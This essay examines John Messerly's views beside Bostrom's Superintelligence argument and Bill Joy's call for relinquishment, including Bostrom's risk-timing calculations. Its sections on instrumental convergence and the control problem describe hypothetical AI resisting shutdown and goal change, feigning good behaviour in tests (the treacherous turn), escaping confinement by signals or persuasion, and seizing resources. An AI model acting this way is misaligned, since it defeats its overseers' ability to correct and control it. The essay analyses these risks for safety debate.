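# John G. Messerly on Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence and existential risk from AI

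## Who is John Messerly, and what does Bostrom's Superintelligence argue?

John G. Messerly is an American philosopher who writes about the meaning of life, evolution and the future of technology, chiefly on his blog, *Reason and Meaning*. On the blog he has discussed *Superintelligence*, in which the Swedish-born philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) argued that machines much more intelligent than people could one day drive humanity extinct, and that nobody yet knows how to make such machines safe. Messerly had earlier replied to a comparable warning from the computer scientist Bill Joy, who wanted researchers to stop pursuing certain dangerous kinds of knowledge. Bostrom co-founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), which made Messerly an affiliate scholar in 2014.

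### Messerly and the IEET

Messerly took his doctorate at Saint Louis University with a dissertation on Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist who studied how children learn. In *Piaget's Conception of Evolution* (1992), he traced how Piaget criticised both Lamarck and Darwin and then developed his own theory, in which organisms organise themselves and so steer the evolution of their bodies and minds toward greater equilibrium. Messerly thought the details of Piaget's biology were suspect but accepted his main conclusion, that evolution is an orderly, rational process by which mind adapts to reality. His book of the same title (1996) was a Choice Outstanding Academic Book, according to the bookseller AbeBooks' author page, *John G. Messerly*.

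He then taught for many years in the philosophy and computer science departments at the University of Texas at Austin. In *New Affiliate Scholars*, the IEET's notice of his appointment, Messerly (2014) mentions courses there on the ethics and philosophy of emerging technologies, a later post at Seattle University, and dozens of articles, mostly on transhumanist themes. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, death and low intelligence. By then his interest had shifted from Piaget to whether cosmic and technological evolution can shed light on the meaning of life. His best-known book, listed in Salon's *John G. Messerly* as *The Meaning of Life: Religious, Philosophical, Scientific, and Transhumanist Perspectives*, covers this subject. Oxford University Press lists his blog among its online resources on the meaning of life, next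 to the entries in two standard encyclopedias of philosophy.

The IEET is a small nonprofit think tank that Bostrom and the bioethicist James Hughes founded in 2004. IEET's *2024 Progress Report & 2025 Plans* (2024) calls its outlook "technoprogressive", meaning that new technology can make people freer and happier if it is safe and available to everyone. The institute places itself between "bioconservatives", who would forbid human enhancement, and enthusiasts who reject regulation. It expects that within fifty years people will live healthy lives well past the age of 100 and brains will be merged with computers.

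Messerly's readers shared those hopes, which gave them a stake in Bostrom's book. Artificial intelligence was one of the technologies that were supposed to deliver long lives and better minds, but Bostrom, a founder of their own institute, described how it might kill everyone first. In 2016 the IEET published Messerly's article *How Science Can Make Us Immortal*. The extract on Live Forever Club's *John G. Messerly* opens with the remark that many respectable scientists now think humans can overcome death.

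The institute's writers took the book seriously and disagreed about it. By August 2014 the philosopher John Danaher was working through the argument premise by premise on the IEET site. A year later the sociologist Steve Fuller wrote there that Bostrom's idea of existential risk was "rather un-transhumanist in spirit", because it treats radical change as a threat to prevent, while a transhumanist ought to look for opportunity in it. Fuller also asked where the cyborgs were, since people might merge with their machines instead of facing them as rivals. The second complaint is a little unfair, since the book has a section on brain–computer interfaces and another on copying human brains into software. The first is a fair description of Bostrom's temperament, but it doesn't address his premises.

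### The argument, step by step

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, and he argues that it would be dangerous.

1. Machines may come to match people in general intelligence, that is, in common sense and in the ability to learn, reason and plan across many domains.
2. An intelligence explosion may follow. Designing machines is itself an intellectual task, so a machine that is good enough at it could build a better designer, which could build a better one again, and machine intelligence would rise very fast.
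3. The first superintelligence may gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival and no government could stop it from shaping the future.
4. Its goals need not be humane. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
5. Whatever its final goal, it would probably have reasons to resist being stopped and to acquire resources, because both help with nearly any goal. This is the instrumental convergence thesis.
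6. People consist of useful matter, they depend on more of it, and they might interfere. So a plausible default outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

The second step is much older than the book. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 called the first "ultraintelligent machine" the last invention people need ever make. Most of Bostrom's book is about the proviso Good added, that the machine must be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

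Bostrom reports an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years in farming societies and every 6.3 years in industrial ones. Another jump of that size would mean a doubling about every two weeks. Many writers on "the singularity" extend growth curves to predict an intelligence explosion, but Bostrom puts little weight on this approach, and his argument doesn't depend on Hanson's numbers.

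The most natural objection to step 4 is that a really intelligent being would see that some goals are stupid or cruel. Bostrom (2012) responds in *The Superintelligent Will*, the paper in which he set out steps 4 and 5, by defining "intelligence" as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. That man may be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner. Bostrom argues similarly that even if there are moral truths that move anyone who fully grasps them, a machine might plan superbly and lack whatever it takes to grasp them.

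He allows small exceptions. For example, a clever mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay clever for long. He adds a larger limit in a footnote, where he says that the thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goal are possible, and does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a machine any particular goal.

For step 5, Bostrom lists five things that agents with very different goals would tend to seek: their own survival, the preservation of their present goals, better thinking, better technology, and resources. There are exceptions. A program that expects its makers to replace it with another that has the same goal may have no reason to resist, and an agent surrounded by equally powerful rivals may lose more than it gains by grabbing resources.

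Bostrom's best-known example shows how the last three steps fit together. An AI manages a factory, and its only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. By orthogonality, becoming superintelligent makes it better at making paperclips but gives it no reason to find them pointless. By instrumental convergence, it has reasons, none of them malicious, to do things nobody asked for. There will be fewer paperclips if its owners switch it off or change its goal, so it has a reason to prevent both. It also has a reason to keep acquiring matter and energy, because more of them always means more paperclips. If it also has a decisive strategic advantage, it converts the Earth into paperclips and then starts on the rest of the reachable universe.

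Bostrom considers the obvious fix of giving the AI a more limited goal, but finds problems with each version. If the goal is to make at least a million paperclips, an AI that reasons carefully is never quite certain it has succeeded, since it might have miscounted or its memory might be faulty. It therefore keeps making more to reduce the tiny chance of failure. If the goal is exactly a million, it stops production but keeps counting and inspecting the paperclips, and builds ever more computers to check its own reasoning. A target range, such as 999,000 to 1,001,000, fails in the same way. The AI could instead be built to accept the first plan it finds with a 95% chance of success, but that plan might involve taking over everything. Bostrom doesn't claim that no fix exists, but he argues that it is far easier to convince oneself that one has found a fix than to find one.

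### The control problem

*Superintelligence* opens with a fable, which its publisher reprinted as *The unfinished fable of the sparrows*. A flock of sparrows flies off to find an owl's egg, hoping that a grown owl will build their nests and watch for the cat. They leave the question of how to tame an owl for later. Two or three stay behind to work on it, but they have no owl to practise on and are afraid that the others will return before they have an answer.

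The sparrows' difficulty illustrates what Bostrom calls the control problem, which is how to ensure that a superintelligence does what its makers want. He compares it to a familiar problem in economics, getting an employee or contractor to act in the employer's interest. Background checks and audits help with human agents but wouldn't do much against an agent that can out-think the auditors.

Bostrom describes two kinds of methods for controlling a superintelligence. Capability control limits what the system can do. Its makers might confine it to a box with no network connection, reward it for cooperating, deliberately keep it less capable than it could be, or install tripwires that shut it down if it misbehaves. Motivation selection shapes the system's goals.

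Engineers could not learn whether a machine is safe by the natural method of confining it and releasing it once it had behaved well for long enough, because a hostile machine that was clever enough would also behave well in order to get out. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn, in which the system cooperates while it is weak and stops when it is strong enough that opposition no longer matters.

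Confining a superintelligent machine can also fail. Even without robotic arms, it might generate radio signals by moving electrons around its own circuits. Its keepers could surround it with a metal mesh to block the signals, but it might still persuade them to let it out. The more they isolate the machine, the less useful it is to them, and complete isolation would make it useless.

Rewards look more promising at first. Bostrom describes a machine that values secret strings of numbers, which its makers hand over one at a time. The first string gives it 99% of all the satisfaction it could ever have, the second 99% of what remains, and so on, so it has little to gain from long-term plotting. If rebelling always carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next string, and cooperating less than 1%, the machine does best by cooperating. The arithmetic is correct, but the scheme works only if the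 machine trusts people to keep handing over the strings and people can tell whether its work is really in their interest.

Bostrom wants to use capability control to buy time, which he thinks it can do. He calls physical confinement "icing on the cake". Betz (2017), who reconstructs the book's reasoning in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, puts the conclusion more starkly: only motivation selection has any chance of averting the takeover.

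That is hard as well. Bostrom considers writing the goals or rules in directly, giving the system only modest ambitions, having it work out what its makers would want on reflection, and starting with a mind that already has decent motives and making it smarter. Writing goals in directly runs into what he calls perverse instantiation. If the goal is to make people smile, the system could achieve it by paralysing their faces into a smile. A superintelligence would probably understand that nobody meant this, but it would still pursue the goal it was given. Danaher notes that the AI researcher Richard Loosemore has disputed this argument, saying it assumes one particular way of building an AI. Any method has to be working before the system becomes superintelligent, because afterwards the system would have both the motive and the power to refuse correction.

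### What Bostrom asserts and what he only suggests

Bostrom is more confident in some of the six steps than in others. He treats the first three as possibilities. He thinks it "somewhat likely" that machines will surpass human general intelligence this century, but says that nobody knows. He says the first superintelligence "might" get a decisive advantage, and spends a chapter on what that would depend on. He is much more confident about orthogonality and instrumental convergence, though the first concerns what is possible and the second what is likely.

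The conclusion is uncertain because the early steps are. Bostrom calls catastrophe "a plausible default outcome", phrases the chapter title as a question, and admits right after giving the argument that it has loose ends. Others have since stated the conclusion more strongly. A ten-year retrospective in Quillette (2024) outlines the argument with doom as the "very likely" default. Bostrom somewhat encourages this reading himself, since he opens the next chapter by calling catastrophe "the default outcome", without "plausible", though only in a conditional.

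Bostrom's most certain-sounding claims are usually conditional. He argues that if an unfriendly superintelligence exists and has the advantage, it is too late. In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, published in the IEET's own journal, the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016) responds to this conditional reasoning. He grants that people could do little against a superintelligence that had formed the goal of destroying them, but denies that Bostrom's thought experiments make such a goal likely. He expects ordinary progress in AI to solve the control problem along the way.

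Agar has identified the weakest step in Bostrom's argument, the move from "its goals could be anything" to "its goals will probably be bad for us". To support it, Bostrom claims that a simple goal like calculating the digits of pi is technically much easier to build in than a humane one, so without special effort the first superintelligence may well end up with a goal of that sort. This is an engineering claim that depends on how people actually build these machines, so the orthogonality thesis can't settle it.

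Bostrom warns in the preface to *Superintelligence* that many of the book's points are "probably wrong" and that he may have missed something that overturns his conclusions. He still thinks the alternative views are substantially worse, including the common assumption that people can safely ignore superintelligence for now.

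## What does Messerly accept in Bostrom's case, and what does he question?

Messerly accepts that superintelligence could turn out badly, but he wants people to pursue it anyway. He argues this in *Will Superintelligences Experience Philosophical Distress?* (Messerly, 2015), a short post published by the IEET on 16 February 2015 and also by the transhumanist site h+. He doesn't mention Bostrom or *Superintelligence* in the post, and the danger he considers, that superintelligent minds might learn things that make them unhappy, is much milder than extinction. One short post is weak evidence of what he thinks of Bostrom's whole argument, and it can't show whether his view changed.

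The post begins with three old questions about what is real, what is valuable and whether we are free. Most people assume that this world is real, that happiness is valuable and that they are free. A superintelligence might discover that it lives in a simulation, that happiness is unsatisfactory or that free will is an illusion, and it might dislike these answers. Messerly therefore writes that superintelligence may be "as much of a curse as a blessing".

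Messerly then says that he isn't too concerned. He thinks people can either stay as ignorant as they are now or become more intelligent, and he would rather know the truth. He writes, "I don't want to be human; I want to be post-human." He admits he doesn't know whether people will make a better reality, and quotes Tennyson's Ulysses, who sets sail knowing that the sea may drown him.

Messerly engages with only the first of the six steps in Bostrom's argument, that machines may come to match people in general intelligence. He treats superintelligence as a real possibility, without giving a date or choosing between smarter machines and smarter people. He takes no position on whether there would be an intelligence explosion, whether the first superintelligence could overpower everyone else, or whether it would seek survival and resources whatever its goals. He doesn't discuss extinction either.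 His brief remarks on the choice of an AI's goals bear on the fourth step, the orthogonality thesis.

### Common ground

Messerly's worry about simulations comes from an argument Bostrom published in 2003. An ancestor simulation is a computer simulation of earlier people, detailed enough that the simulated people are conscious. Bostrom argued that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisation like ours survives long enough to run such simulations, almost none that could run them do, or we are almost certainly living in one. If people began running ancestor simulations in large numbers, the first two would look much less likely. Messerly is therefore right that learning to run them would give people more reason to suspect they live in one.

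In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that a machine that thought it might be in a simulation could decide to behave well in case the simulators were watching and would reward it. This would work only if the machine took the possibility seriously and wanted something that simulators could give or withhold. The idea is one of the more speculative in the book, but it shows that a discovery Messerly expects to be distressing could also make a machine safer.

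Both men also expect superintelligent minds to be better at philosophy than people are. In his last chapter, Bostrom suggests that philosophers could leave some of the eternal questions to their "hopefully more competent successors". He wants them to spend the time making such successors more likely to exist. Messerly shares the hope but doesn't discuss the work Bostrom thinks it depends on.

### An AI that pursues happiness

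Messerly gives the example that people might "program AIs to pursue happiness, and find out that happiness isn't worthwhile". He doesn't say what the AIs would do next.

A very intelligent AI might find this out for itself and still not stop. Bostrom's point that a superb planner might be unable to grasp moral truths doesn't cover a machine that does grasp them. *Superintelligence 9*, from an online reading group on his book, takes up that case. David Hume held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, which would settle the matter, but Bostrom avoids relying on Hume, who may have been wrong. He argues instead that a machine could have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs. It might also be so alien that it had nothing much like human beliefs and desires. Such a machine could prove that happiness is worthless and keep producing it without distress.

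Bostrom's reply shows only that such a machine is possible. Messerly is writing about "our superintelligent descendents", some of whom might begin as human beings or as copies of human brains. Those descendants could well keep the human habit of asking whether their goals are worth having, so the reply doesn't rule out Messerly's worry about them. The worry is still fairly weak. Afflictor expects a superintelligence to adapt to disappointing news at least as well as people do, and Messerly gives no reason to think greater intelligence would make a mind worse at coping.

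The example is more troubling if people build the machine before they learn that they were wrong about what matters. According to Bostrom's fifth step, an AI with the goal of producing happiness has a reason to stop anyone from changing that goal, so its makers might be unable to correct their mistake.

Bostrom takes this possibility very seriously. He points out that no ethical theory has the support of most philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong, and it would be reckless to fix today's opinions in a machine forever. Even people who were sure that only pleasure matters would have to settle many questions before they could program that goal into a machine, such as whether two identical copies of a brain state contain twice the pleasure of one, and whether pleasure can cancel out pain. Perverse instantiation is also a danger, since the machine might simply put electrodes in the pleasure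 centres of people's brains.

Bostrom prefers to specify the goal indirectly. He discusses a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky to have the machine work out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, and act on that. If the machine found that better-informed people would not value happiness, it would stop pursuing it. This directly answers Messerly's example, though people might still disagree after all that reflection, and someone would have to decide whose wishes count. The example itself supports Bostrom's case, because it shows why a well-meant goal could be dangerous to build in.

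### Who becomes more intelligent?

Messerly's reason for going ahead is much less convincing as a reply to Bostrom. He offers a choice between staying ignorant and becoming more intelligent, but Bostrom is mainly worried that machines will become more intelligent and people won't. An AI that turned the Earth into paperclips might know whether free will exists, but Messerly would not survive to learn the answer. His love of truth gives him a good reason to want to become more intelligent himself, but not to welcome a machine that is more intelligent than he is.

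He might reply that people will improve themselves too. Bostrom agrees that they could, and thinks biological enhancement could produce at least weak forms of superintelligence, but he expects machines to have far more room to improve. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor of 2014 ran at about two billion cycles a second. Signals travel along nerve fibres at 120 metres a second or less, while a computer can send them at the speed of light. These differences make it hard to see how an enhanced brain could keep up with machines for long, although they don't measure intelligence.

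Messerly would prefer copying human minds into computers, because people would then get the faster hardware themselves. Bostrom considers this route at length and isn't reassured. Copied minds would compete for work, and employers could make unlimited copies of the most productive ones. Over time this might favour minds that worked constantly and enjoyed nothing, or that were no longer conscious. The result could be a rich and technologically advanced society with nobody in it to benefit. Its members would be humanity's descendants in a sense, but would lack the understanding that Messerly wants from being post-human. Bostrom doesn't claim to know how likely this is.

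Bostrom still shares Messerly's ambition. By his definition, permanent ignorance at humanity's current level could itself count as an existential catastrophe. But Messerly treats the danger of pursuing that ambition as one that a person may accept for himself, as Tennyson's Ulysses does. Ulysses leaves his son at home to govern Ithaca and risks only himself and his crew, whereas a hostile superintelligence would also kill people who had never agreed to the risk.

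## Why did Messerly reject Bill Joy's call to give up dangerous technologies?

Messerly welcomed the future that Joy feared, in which intelligent machines don't need people. His reply to Joy, *I'm glad the future doesn't need us* (Messerly, 2003), offered "a critique of Joy's pessimistic futurism" and appeared in *Computers and Society*, a newsletter of the Association for Computing Machinery. He published another critique of Joy on his blog on 17 February 2016. He gave his clearest reason for this attitude in his 2015 post on superintelligence, where he says that he would rather understand more and become post-human than stay as he is. That explains why Joy's proposal would not appeal to him, but it doesn't show that Joy was wrong about the danger.

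### Joy's case for relinquishment

Joy had helped to found the computer company Sun Microsystems and was its chief scientist, so he was not hostile to technology in general. In 1998 the inventor Ray Kurzweil told him in a hotel bar that people were going to become robots or merge with them. Joy wrote in *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in *Wired* in April 2000, that the subject still haunted him. He had come to think that genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) were dangerous in a way that earlier technologies were not.

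Joy's main reason for wanting to give up these technologies was that their products could copy themselves. One robot can become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. In the worst case, which nanotechnologists call "gray goo", tiny machines would multiply until they had destroyed all life on Earth, and a laboratory accident could start it.

Joy also feared deliberate misuse. Building a nuclear weapon took rare materials and closely guarded information, but he thought knowledge alone would be enough to misuse the new technologies, so a single embittered biologist might be able to release a plague.

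Joy worried about intelligent machines even if nobody misused them. People might let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decided better, and eventually depend on them so heavily that switching them off "would amount to suicide". Joy took this argument from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured one of Joy's friends. Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but could not dismiss his reasoning.

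Joy considered two ways of living with the danger. People could settle other planets, but most would stay behind, and those who left might face the same problems. They could also build defences, such as an artificial immune system against runaway nanomachines, but such a system might attack living things. He concluded that the only realistic choice was relinquishment, "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

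Joy cited biological weapons as a precedent, since the United States gave them up unilaterally. Treaties banning biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. Relinquishing the new technologies would require similar inspections on a far larger scale, a code of ethics for scientists, and the courage to report colleagues who broke it. Joy expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy and commercial secrecy.

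Joy's comparison with biological weapons is the weakest part of his essay. Biological weapons have hardly any peaceful use, so a country loses little by giving them up, whereas the research Joy wanted to limit might also cure most diseases. He admitted that the new technologies don't divide neatly into commercial and military ones, but he never explained how inspectors should tell them apart.

Joy was also wrong about some of the timing. He thought it quite likely that "assemblers", machines that can build almost anything from molecules, would exist within twenty years, but none do. But his argument doesn't depend on the date, and he gave 2030 as the earliest likely year for an intelligent robot.

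### Where Messerly and Joy part

Joy doubted that a person whose mind had been copied into a machine would still be that person, or even human. He wrote that the robots "would in no sense be our children". Messerly disagreed in a 2015 post, calling superintelligent beings our descendants. If they are, a future that doesn't need us is no more tragic than one in which children outlive their parents.

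They also disagree about near immortality, which Messerly wanted and Joy was prepared to give up. Joy warned against pursuing it without considering the added risk of extinction. According to Live Forever Club, Messerly's article on scientific immortality came out five days before his second critique of Joy.

Someone who wants these technologies might object to relinquishment because he thinks Joy exaggerated the danger, no government could enforce a ban, or the benefits are worth the risk. Max More, in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), called relinquishment both unworkable and ethically appalling. More was a leading transhumanist, but his reasons are not evidence of Messerly's. Messerly's title shows that he welcomed the outcome and thought Joy too gloomy, but not which of Joy's premises he disputed or whether he had changed his mind about any of them by 2016.

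Joy was pessimistic about what the technologies would do if people went on developing them, but fairly optimistic that people could agree to stop. He ended his essay by saying that the human capacity for caring gave him hope. Many of his critics instead trusted the technology and doubted that anyone could hold it back.

### Why an answer to Joy need not answer Bostrom

Joy wanted people to stop pursuing the most dangerous kinds of knowledge, whereas Bostrom wants them to build a superintelligence once they have solved the control problem. Joy was mostly afraid that powerful tools would spread to millions of people, any of whom might misuse them, while Bostrom is mostly afraid of one machine with its own goals and the power to impose them.

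If a worldwide ban could never work, Joy's remedy would fail, but Bostrom's problem would become more urgent because somebody would build a superintelligence anyway. If governments found a reliable defence against engineered plagues, that would remove one of Joy's worst fears but would not make a superintelligence any safer.

Messerly's gladness has the same limitation. It is a reasonable reply to Joy if the machines that replace people are wiser and happier than people, but Bostrom's paperclip maker would also replace people. To answer Bostrom, Messerly would need a reason to expect worthy successors.

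Agar thinks that Bostrom is closer to Joy than he admits. He reads *Superintelligence* as a call to delay human-level AI until the control problem is solved. But if a superintelligence could get round every safeguard, he argues, delay would achieve nothing and the only effective response would be to abandon AI. This would be a good objection if Bostrom relied on outwitting the machine, but he mainly hopes to give it acceptable goals before it becomes superintelligent. It would then have no reason to get round the safeguards, and more time would help people learn how to give it those goals.

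### Two objections to caution

Fuller and Agar, who both wrote for the IEET, think Bostrom too cautious, but for different reasons.

Fuller, who wanted Bostrom to look for opportunity in upheaval, takes Herman Kahn as his model in the IEET essay. Kahn was a RAND Corporation strategist who planned for life after a nuclear war. Fuller credits Kahn's projections with giving people in the 1960s reasons to promote racially mixed marriages and surroundings suited to disabled people. He recommends imagining that a disaster has already happened and redesigning the world so that people could carry on regardless.

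That is sensible advice for disasters that leave survivors. Fuller thinks these are much more likely than total annihilation, and he may well be right about nuclear war or climate change. But he gives no reason to expect a superintelligence to leave survivors, and it would not stop if the remaining people were still in its way. He also concedes that those who die in an upheaval might not agree with the survivors that it was all for the best.

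Agar thinks this catastrophe is very improbable and doesn't justify delaying the benefits of AI. He doesn't look for any good in it. He likens the control problem to building a longer-lasting car battery, not to bringing back a live *Tyrannosaurus* by time travel. In 2015 the best Tesla could travel 435 kilometres on one charge. Nobody knew exactly how to build a battery that would last for 600, but it was reasonable to expect one because battery makers only had to continue what they were doing. No existing line of research leads to bringing back a *Tyrannosaurus* by time travel.

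Agar bases this on how unevenly AI had progressed. Machines had beaten people at chess, which people find hard, but had trouble with tasks people find easy, such as making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 and could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city, but it could not plan a trip there. Agar expects machines to gradually acquire the ability to form and carry out plans, which would give people ample protection.

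The battery is a poor comparison because a battery can't deceive its testers, whereas a treacherous turn involves performing well in tests in order to act differently later. A gradual increase in ability doesn't rule out that deception. Agar also confuses physical skill with planning. A machine that couldn't find the coffee might still plan very well and act through the internet.

Still, he is right that people can overreact to an unlikely disaster when the benefits of going ahead are large. The amount of risk worth taking depends on the size of those benefits, and Bostrom has since tried to calculate that amount.

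### How much risk is worth taking?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing. He deliberately considers only the interests of people already alive.

He begins with a choice between launching a superintelligence now and never launching one. Without it, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. With it, he supposes, everyone would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they lived. That rate is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching increases life expectancy when

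(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

The two sides are equal when the risk *x* is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth as much as 40 years for certain. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, describes Bostrom as accepting a "non-zero" chance of the death of the species, which greatly understates a break-even risk this high.

The 97% depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. The 97% also assumes that people value a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. When Bostrom instead discounts future years by 3% a year, the break-even risk falls to about 44%. If he also assumes that life after success would be twice as good, and that people value each extra year somewhat less the more they already have, it is about 61%. Even the lowest of these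 figures is far above the risk most people would accept from a new medicine, though patients rarely have to choose between a new medicine and death.

The surgery comparison has the same flaw as Messerly's Ulysses comparison, because a patient who chooses surgery doesn't also risk everyone else's life. Bostrom recognises that people have conflicting interests in when to launch. The old and the sick have less to lose from an early launch, while the young and healthy have time to wait for a safer one.

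### When waiting makes it safer

People could delay building the machine while researchers make it safer, so "now or never" is an artificial choice. In Bostrom's model, about 2.5% of the people now alive would die during each year of delay. Waiting is still worthwhile as long as another year of safety work raises the chance of success by a larger proportion than that.

Let *p*₀ be the risk today and *r* the continuous rate at which it falls. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400). Without any discount for the future, the best delay *t* is

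*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

and if the formula gives a negative number, the best time to launch is now. Starting from a 50% risk, it gives these results:

| Fall in risk each year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

In the middle case, launching at once would give people an average of 700 more years of life, and waiting 9.4 years would raise that to about 910, even though a fifth of them would die in the meantime. The delay is shorter in the other two cases, because people die faster than the odds improve when safety improves by only 1% a year, and the safety work is finished quickly when it improves by 90% a year.

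Bostrom expects safety to improve fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, and then more slowly. He therefore favours moving quickly until the system exists, then pausing briefly before releasing it widely ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). Pausing too early might use up people's patience before the pause could do much good. A worldwide ban might drive the work into secret programmes or become what he calls a "permanent relinquishment" of advanced AI.

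Joy intended that permanence. Bostrom's calculation is a serious answer to him because it estimates what relinquishment would lose, which Joy mentioned only in passing. It answers Bostrom's own book much less well, because the result depends on how likely the machine is to kill everyone and how quickly safety research can reduce that risk, and the calculation takes both numbers as given.

Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Häggström's reading is a fair account of the paper's "swift to harbor" advice but a less fair account of its advice on pausing.

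The larger question is whether only people now alive should count. In a note to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had also planned to analyse which timing would minimise existential risk, but left this for future work "which might never get done". He had pointed out in 2003 that if future generations count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it makes extinction less likely.

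The middle case in the table assumes that all that matters is whether humanity survives to have a long future. Deaths from old age during the delay then no longer count against waiting, and the only reason not to wait is the chance that something else destroys humanity first. If that chance were one in a thousand each year, a purely illustrative number, the best delay would rise from 9.4 years to about 38, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to just under 1%. By then about three in five of the people now alive would have died.
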